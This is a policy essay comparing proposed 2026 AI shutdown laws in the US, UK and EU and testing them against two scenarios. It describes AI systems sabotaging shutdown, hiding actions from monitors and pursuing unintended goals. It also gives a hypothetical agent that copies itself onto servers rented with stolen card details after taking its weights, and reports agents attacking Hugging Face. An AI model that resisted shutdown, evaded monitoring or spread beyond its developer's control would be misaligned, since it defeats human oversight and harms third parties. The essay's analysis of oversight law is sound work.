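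It is harder to tell whether an AI shutdown is still needed than whether a curfew is, because a government can lift a curfew, watch what happens and reimpose it. A model cannot attack anyone while it is off, so two weeks without incidents does not show whether it is safe. Officials could cite those weeks as evidence that the shutdown works, and the company could cite them as evidence that the danger has passed. Both sides need tests of the model on an isolated system to support their claims.

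A lawmaker could deal with the restart in at least three ways.

Under automatic lapse, the model can return to full service when the order ends. This gives the strongest protection against an official who wants to keep a rival's or critic's product offline. It suits brief pauses and shutdowns that rested on weak evidence. It is dangerous if the approvers cannot meet in time to renew the order, because an attacker could bring the model back by disrupting their communications.

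An emergency shutdown can **lapse into a milder restriction**, under which the model returns, but perhaps only for vetted customers or without the tools that let it act on other computers. Lutnick did something similar with Mythos 5, letting trusted partners use it on 26 June and lifting the remaining restrictions four days later. The milder restriction needs its own end date, or a temporary shutdown could become permanent government control over who may use a model. The rules for choosing customers also need to be public, to limit favouritism.

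**Renewal on fresh evidence before a different body.** Officials can keep the model off after the order expires only by persuading people who did not approve the original order, because the first approvers may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Officials must also present evidence obtained since the last decision, such as a new test of the model or the result of an attempted repair. The new body will know less about the case, so it needs the original file and enough time to read it.

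An example shows when a restricted restart is worth having. Suppose restarting a model without restrictions would do 100 units of harm if it is still dangerous, and keeping a safe model off for another month would do 10. Suppose also that a restricted restart would do 10 units of harm if the model is dangerous and 2 if it is safe. The table gives the expected harm from each choice.

| Chance that the model is still dangerous | Full restart | Restricted restart | Stay off |
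|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 60.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 |

With these invented figures, the restricted restart is best when the chance of danger is between about 2 and 44 per cent. Officials are likely to face that much uncertainty two weeks into an incident. But the result depends on how much harm the restriction prevents. If it prevented only half, the expected harm of the restricted restart in the middle row would rise to 11.6, and staying off would be better. For a model that had already escaped its developer's controls, a restriction on customers might prevent very little.

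Companies and officials could both try to exploit an end date. A company might delay safety tests until the order ran out, so a judge should be able to extend the order by the length of any delay the company caused. Officials might let an order lapse and issue an identical one the next morning, so the law should treat a second order on the same facts as a renewal and apply the stricter test for renewals.

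The options also work well together. One possible sequence for a model that has caused a serious incident would be:

1. The first order stops the model for at most seven days.
2. Officials can extend the full stop by up to 30 days at a time, but only with fresh test results and the approval of a different body.
3. If they do not get an extension, the model can return under restrictions for up to 30 days.
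4. The restrictions then end automatically, unless officials win approval to keep them on the same terms.

These periods are only examples. The sequence prevents a missed deadline from abruptly restoring full service, but the measure still ends 37 days after it began if officials do nothing. A company with a safe model could therefore face a month of unnecessary restrictions. It should be able to request an earlier end at any time, as under the asymmetric quorum rules for lifting measures.

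An expiring shutdown order lapses unless someone renews it, whereas AI chips that need regular licences stop working if nobody acts. A legislature that adopted both would have to decide whether the chips may run when the order has lapsed but the licensing body has not met.

### Measures that outlast their end date

An end date cannot undo an irreversible measure. If officials delete the only copy of a model's weights under a seven-day order, the developer does not get them back when the order expires. Retraining the model might be very expensive and would not reproduce it exactly.

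The law should require a waiting period before a model is deleted, instead of a time limit afterwards. Officials could first order the company to disconnect the model and lock the weights away. They could delete the weights only after a full hearing and a chance to appeal. The permission to delete should expire if they do not use it soon, just as FBI agents have at most 14 days to carry out a warrant to enter hacked computers. Otherwise officials could delete the weights a year later, when the facts had changed.

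Removing a runaway copy from a stranger's server is less drastic if the developer still has the original. The removal may need to happen within hours, because the copy could spread further. Even then, officials should usually keep an encrypted copy as evidence.

When an order lapses, the company could also publish the model's weights, and no new order could recall them. A ban on publishing the weights should therefore have a separate, longer time limit than the shutdown. The company could serve its customers once the shutdown ended, so the ban would cost it less than staying offline. The ban would still need a firm end date. If officials could renew it indefinitely, it would amount to a permanent prohibition on releasing an open-weight model, which a legislature should decide openly.

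## The shutdown laws proposed in 2026, tested on two scenarios

The two most detailed shutdown proposals of 2026 are an American bill and an amendment to a British one. Neither sets an end date for a shutdown order or requires a second person's consent to issue one. They differ a good deal in what must have gone wrong before an official can act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. In September, TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* described the bill as still in "very early stages of development".

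The bill would first require large AI companies to keep, at all times, the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down. The requirement would apply to a company that earns at least $500 million a year from an AI system it offers to others, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would update both definitions every year.

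The bill would also let the Secretary issue emergency orders after a "covered incident". The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
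- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second kind requires harm. An AI office assistant that hid a failed task from its monitoring software could arguably count as the third. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary may order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

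However, an emergency order requires that an incident has already occurred, so a dangerous ability that a model has not yet used would not justify one. Supporters describe a broader power. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing rules for companies.

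Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the July attack on Hugging Face and the Fable 5 affair, in which it says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill fits neither case well. In the Fable 5 affair, the Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and it then did what they asked, which is hard to describe as any of the four incidents. The Hugging Face attack began inside an evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion for structured testing covered it. That exclusion probably doesn't extend to breaking into another company's live systems, but the drafters should make this explicit. It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model that its developer has not released, since such a model has no customers and earns no revenue.

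A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (automatically collected data about how the system ran), warn users and confirm that it has complied, which CISA then checks. These rules help investigators because they stop the company from deleting evidence during the shutdown. The government's record of its own decision would be less complete. The Secretary must report to Congress on the finding that prompted the order, the actions ordered and the company's name, but has no deadline and need not mention that the two officials consulted had objected.

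The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. It might do better to go there first, because that court usually treats an order as not yet final for a party that has asked the agency to reconsider it.

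The court could suspend the order while it considers the case, though the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The judges could examine the evidence more closely than they could have in June because the bill, unlike the export-control statute, does not exempt its orders from the Administrative Procedure Act. But the bill allows only the company that received the order to challenge it this way. A customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the Fable order, would need another basis for a claim.

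Few companies could afford to disobey while they waited. After a hearing, a company can be fined up to $20 million a day for breaching an emergency order. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the model.

### A British amendment and the government's alternative

In Britain the argument is about amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a clause titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026). It would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system it runs.

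The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something has compromised an important network, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This threshold is much higher than those for three of the House bill's four incidents.

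Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would need secure channels for receiving orders and would have to hold regular emergency exercises. They could not reopen until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. That condition deals with part of the restart problem, but it also keeps a data centre shut by default, with no date on which anyone must justify the closure.

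The clause requires written notice only of action already taken, and only when ministers use separate enforcement powers against an operator that they believe has broken the rules or is about to. The right to ask the High Court to cancel the action or order compensation also applies only to those powers. An operator could still challenge the original order through judicial review, the ordinary procedure for contesting a minister's decision, but the clause does not provide for this. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes more generous terms, reporting that operators would get as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court.

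The enforcement powers are also broad, and include closing premises, turning off systems and "any other action necessary to control the risk". A minister might claim that the last phrase covers hacking into a server, which in Britain otherwise requires a judicial commissioner's approval. Parliament could avoid the dispute by stating that the clause does not authorise hacking.

Computer Weekly counted 11 supporters among MPs from several parties, but the government did not endorse the clause. It was listed for the Commons debate on 16 June but evidently did not get into the Bill, because in September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, was asking the House of Lords to add a similar power. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling it a "vital safety net", and he stressed that it would be a last resort. Sobel planned a separate AI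 Security Bill, which the BBC said would effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI. By 14 September the government had rejected the calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

The government was also asking for powers that could have some of the same effects. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister give "vendor-related directions" to providers of essential services. The minister would have to consider that a supplier's goods or services create or could create a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. A direction could ban the use of a service or require its removal. The wording seems broad enough for a minister to order every listed British hospital and power company to stop using a particular AI model,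 while other customers could keep using it.

Before giving a direction, the minister would have to consult the supplier and the organisation that uses its services, unless consultation was impracticable or contrary to national security. The minister could also, on national security grounds, withhold the reasons for the direction and forbid that organisation to reveal that the direction existed. A public notice and an annual count of directions would normally follow, but the minister could leave sensitive matters out of the notice.

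These amendments contain an expiry rule, but it applies to the regulations ministers must make before giving directions, not to the directions themselves. The regulations name the organisations, or kinds of organisation, that can receive directions. Normally both Houses approve them in draft. In an urgent case the minister could make them at once, and they would lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them. If they lapsed, anything already done under them would remain valid, so a direction given in the first week might well survive. The minister could also make new regulations. To limit the directions, Parliament would need to put an end date on each one.

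On 19 October the government tabled a further amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed rules would be set after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as granting very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

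### The European power and ideas from California

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission a power of this kind. It applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind popular chatbots, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the Union. A company that does not comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

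The Act allows a structured dialogue with the company before any request, and the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This process suits a disagreement over a model's safeguards when the matter can wait a few weeks. A company can challenge a binding measure in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

A report published in California in November 2026 proposes that emergency orders take effect immediately, pending court review. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure and withdraw it once the danger had passed. Sobel's clause has neither requirement, and the House bill has only the general requirement of proportionality. A duty to withdraw is weaker than an end date, though, because officials first have to agree that the danger is over.

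California ballot initiative 25-0034 would let a commission, rather than a single official, issue emergency orders. A state might be able to protect such a commission's independence more easily than Congress could. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the president's control of federal agencies and would not by itself let a governor dismiss state commissioners.

The table compares the four national and European powers.

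| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Whose consent is required | First access to a judge | Record | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody's, but the Secretary must consult two officials | D.C. Circuit, after the order | Company keeps weights and telemetry; report to Congress with no deadline | None |
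| Sobel's clause | Reasonable grounds to believe an AI-related security breach poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Nobody's | High Court, after the order | Report to Parliament within seven days | None |
| British vendor directions | Minister considers that a supplier creates, or could create, a national security risk | Secretary of State or another senior minister | Nobody's for a direction; both Houses' for the regulations behind it | Judicial review, after the direction | Public notice that may omit secrets; annual totals | None |
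| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | Measure is necessary and appropriate; some measures need an evaluation first | European Commission | Nobody's | EU courts, after a binding measure | Reasons for a binding decision | None |

None of the four requires a judge's approval before the measure begins.

### An agent copies itself at night

Suppose that at 2 a.m. Washington time, an agent built on an American company's model is copying itself onto rented servers in the United States, Britain and Germany. It paid for the servers with stolen card details, and nobody has been hurt so far.

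Whether the copies can run independently depends on what the agent has copied. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, distinguishes the model from the harness that runs the agent, which he says can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code. If the agent has copied only its harness, every copy still needs to send requests to a model somewhere else. If it has also stolen the model's weights and rented powerful enough machines, the copies can run without the company.

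The House bill helps most in the first case. The Secretary could telephone the two officials, hear their views and order the company to stop answering the agent's requests. If the company could identify the accounts involved, it would have to suspend only those. But Nguyen points out that a harness can switch to another company's model, and eventually to a Chinese one. The Secretary would have to deal with each American company in turn and could not give orders to a Chinese one.

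If the agent has the weights, shutting down the company's service would not affect the copies. The incident would count as a loss of control, because the bill expressly mentions a system that gains access to its own weights without permission. But the Secretary can send an order only to the "covered entity at issue", which would be the AI company. A small firm that rents out servers would not qualify as a covered entity. The bill also doesn't authorise anyone to enter the servers. The FBI could ask a judge for a warrant for the American server, but officials would need help from Britain and Germany with the other two.

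The Secretary might not know about any of this, because the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That is reasonable for a full account, but if an agent is still spreading, the company should phone within the hour. The bill's standing duty would probably save more time than the emergency power. A company that had practised finding and stopping every copy of a model might avoid overlooking a running version, as OpenAI staff at first did in July.

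Sobel's clause has an advantage in Britain because it applies to data centres. The operator would already have a secure line to the government, and staff would have rehearsed the procedure. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in one building could be "trivially easy", for example by cutting its power or internet access.

However, the minister might not be allowed to give the order. Renting a server with a stolen card is fraud, but it may not compromise any of the important networks the clause protects. The clause also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and an escaped copy that serves nobody might not meet that definition. The minister could argue that the copy and the company's public model are the same system, but that is a poor argument to rely on in an emergency.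 The drafters could fix the definition by adding AI systems running without their operator's permission.

If the conditions were met, the minister could shut down the whole data centre to stop one rented machine. The clause does not require the minister to try disconnecting the machine first. The Californian report's rule on the least restrictive measure would prevent that mistake.

The other two powers would be of little use that night. A British vendor direction could require a hospital to stop using the model, but would not cover a copy on a stranger's server. The Commission could press the AI company to withdraw its model from the European market, but the German server would keep running. German police would have to rely on national law.

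The quickest solution might therefore be for the company's staff to phone the three hosting firms, which could suspend the accounts for fraud. That requires no new power, but someone at each firm has to answer. A law could help by requiring hosting firms to keep an emergency contact on duty. If a firm refused to act, the law could also let an on-call judge order it to freeze the server and preserve its contents. Getting the judge's approval would take some time, but in this scenario probably less than finding the servers and the right people to call.

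### An official shuts down a critic's model

Now suppose the head of an AI company criticises the government's military use of AI in a television interview. A week later, an official orders the company to shut down its main model everywhere, citing a real but minor incident in which the model hid a mistake from a customer's monitoring software. The incident harmed no one, and the company had already fixed the fault.

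Under the House bill, that could well be a covered incident, since concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism is enough. The bill excludes structured testing, so officials could not use the many published experiments in which researchers deliberately provoke a model into deceiving them. But a popular model is likely to produce examples in ordinary use. To take invented figures, if it hid something in one conversation in ten million and held 100 million conversations a day, there would be ten possible incidents daily. A trigger with no harm threshold can therefore give an official many pretexts to choose from.

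The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither would have a veto. Even if they warned that the case was very weak, the Secretary could go ahead and leave the warning out of the report to Congress.

The company's best hope would be to argue in court that a worldwide shutdown is plainly not proportionate to one hidden mistake that the company has already corrected. This is a much stronger position than Anthropic had in June. The company could also use the preserved telemetry to show the judges what the model had done.

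Even so, the model would stay off until the judges acted. If the company first asked the Secretary to reconsider, it could lose up to a week, taking two days to file the request and waiting five more for an answer. The Secretary would lose nothing by ignoring the request. If the company won only after several months, many of its customers would have gone elsewhere, which might have been the official's aim.

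With an automatic end date, the Secretary would have to go to court rather than the company. If the order lapsed after seven days unless the D.C. Circuit extended it, the Secretary would need to produce evidence within a week. Congress could also require actual or imminent serious harm for a full shutdown, and leave the wider list of incidents for milder measures such as briefly suspending one account.

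The power over individual accounts also needs care. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a breach of the company's terms of service. After an incident, the Secretary may order any action that the bill requires companies to be able to take. The last ground for suspension could cover a journalist who might break a chatbot's terms of service but poses no risk of catastrophe. The proportionality requirement ought to rule out most such abuses, but a suspended user would have no right to petition the Secretary, and only the company could use the bill's route to the D.C. Circuit.

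Sobel's clause is the safest of the four powers in this scenario. One hidden mistake in an office does not compromise an important network, let alone pose a catastrophic risk. A minister who claimed otherwise would have to give Parliament reasons within a week, and members could compare them with the published definition. The company could probably win a judicial review because the minister needs reasonable grounds, which a court can examine. But the model could be off for some time before Parliament or a judge dealt with the order, and if a court upheld the order, it would still have no end date.

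Vendor directions would suit a vindictive minister much better. The minister need only consider a supplier's service a possible risk to national security. The minister could then direct essential services to drop the critic's model and keep the direction secret, without giving reasons. The company might notice only that several large customers had left in the same month. A judge could still review the direction for illegality or irrationality, but the company would first have to find out about it.

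Lord Clement-Jones has proposed an appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, which would decide the case on its merits and could appoint someone to represent a party excluded from secret hearings. This would improve on ordinary judicial review. But the appeal covers only penalties and formal findings that someone has disobeyed a direction, so a hospital that ignored a direction could use it, but the AI company whose product the minister had banned could not. Allowing appeals against the direction itself, including by the supplier, would fix this.

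The Commission would find it harder to maintain a pretext if it had to rely on an evaluation, since the company could challenge the method and results in court. But the condition for requesting a withdrawal is looser. The EU's main advantage here is political, because an official in one member state who disliked the company would have to persuade the Commission to act, though the Commission might have its own reasons to dislike a critic.

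The Senate bill that Rand Paul blocked in September would leave the power to shut systems down with the companies, so an official could not use that power against a critic. But in the first scenario, no one could make a careless company act.

Neither the House bill nor the Senate bill would necessarily protect the company from the method used in June. The House bill does not change the Commerce Department's export powers, so an official with a weak case could send another "is informed" letter instead.

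### Objections and the sponsors' answers

The House bill's drafting date makes it unlikely that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", a concern that Reason reported. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack on Hugging Face and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The incident may still have helped the sponsors get attention.

Adam Thierer also told Reason that by most accounts the July agents were told to do something and did it. He is partly right, since OpenAI had set them hacking tasks, but it had not told them to attack Hugging Face. His point reveals a problem with the bill's wording, because an agent that pursues its developer's chosen goal by means the developer would never have allowed may not have an unintended goal. Lawyers could argue for days over whether it does. The drafters could avoid that question by referring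 to seriously harmful actions that the developer did not authorise, whatever the agent's goal.

Thierer's broader worry is free speech. He regards any government switch for an information or communications system as "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, and he thinks heavy-handed content regulation raises First Amendment problems. Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because it might threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The House bill is narrower, because the Secretary could act only against one company's system after an incident. Still, the second scenario suggests the worry is well founded. A clause forbidding orders based on a company's or a user's opinions would give judges a clear rule to apply, though an official could give a different reason for the order.

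The sponsors answer the charge that the bill goes too far mainly by pointing to its graduated measures, which are meant to match the government's response to the severity of the incident. The list is sensible, ranging from slowing a model down to moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary only has to consider these measures when writing rules for companies, and need not try a milder one before ordering a shutdown. The bill would be closer to its sponsors' description if it required the Secretary to try a milder measure first, except where that would clearly fail.

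Thierer adds that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage without protecting anyone from foreign models. The disadvantage is speculative. Keeping a working off switch would probably cost a company with $500 million in revenue fairly little, although customers might hesitate to depend on a model that a minister could turn off. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the bill's supporters, predicts the opposite in the sponsors' press release: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects companies that can control their agents to win customers in riskier markets. Neither he nor Thierer offers evidence about AI. The drone industry, Thierer's example of overregulation, faced years of approvals before anyone could fly, whereas the House bill requires no approval before release.

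A shutdown measure can be worth having even if it isn't guaranteed to work. In July, revoking passwords and stopping test runs ended the attack while the internet stayed on. Nguyen says that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee that a kill switch works, which may be true for a determined agent with copies in many countries.

In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Under the House bill, the Secretary decides, but it is less clear what an order covers when a model has several versions or has not been released. The most serious question is when a shutdown is justified, because the bill's list of incidents is broad enough to include weak cases and may still miss real emergencies. Sobel's clause,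 by contrast, strictly limits when a minister can act, which could hinder the response when a copy of a model has escaped.

Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) takes its case for legislating from Rozenshtein's analysis of the June order: the government already has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. On this view, if critics defeat the House bill, the government could still shut models down under its export-control power, which has fewer limits. That is a good reason to pass a law, but only if the law also restricts the export-control power.

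As drafted, Sobel's kill-switch clause probably would not help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, although Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said on X that it would. A model still in development is not available to the public or to essential services, and might not have compromised any network. For such a model, the clause mainly provides for exercises at data centres and a six-monthly report on possible causes of emergencies.

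Others in Britain worry more that foreign governments or companies will cut off the country's access. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, citing the American withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreigners four days earlier as a warning about reliance on foreign suppliers. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers are necessary but solve "only half the problem", because foreign governments and companies can already cut Britain off. He has a commercial interest in this view, since he sells the domestic alternative, but the June order is evidence for it, and no British safeguard on shutdown orders would have applied to Lutnick.

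Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* raises a different concern, that the British Bill gives more power to the executive than to those who scrutinise it. The government had proposed 64 amendments by then. Lord Holmes, a peer who has long worked on AI law, says the vendor scheme could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. The scenarios support the general concern, because the government rejected a conspicuous power with a high threshold and a prompt report to Parliament, and asked for a less visible one with a low threshold and optional secrecy.

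The House sponsors also appeal to public opinion, citing a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Klaassen and Frazier cite another poll, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. The 86 per cent figure does not show whether voters want one cabinet secretary to decide when AI companies must use that shutdown capability.
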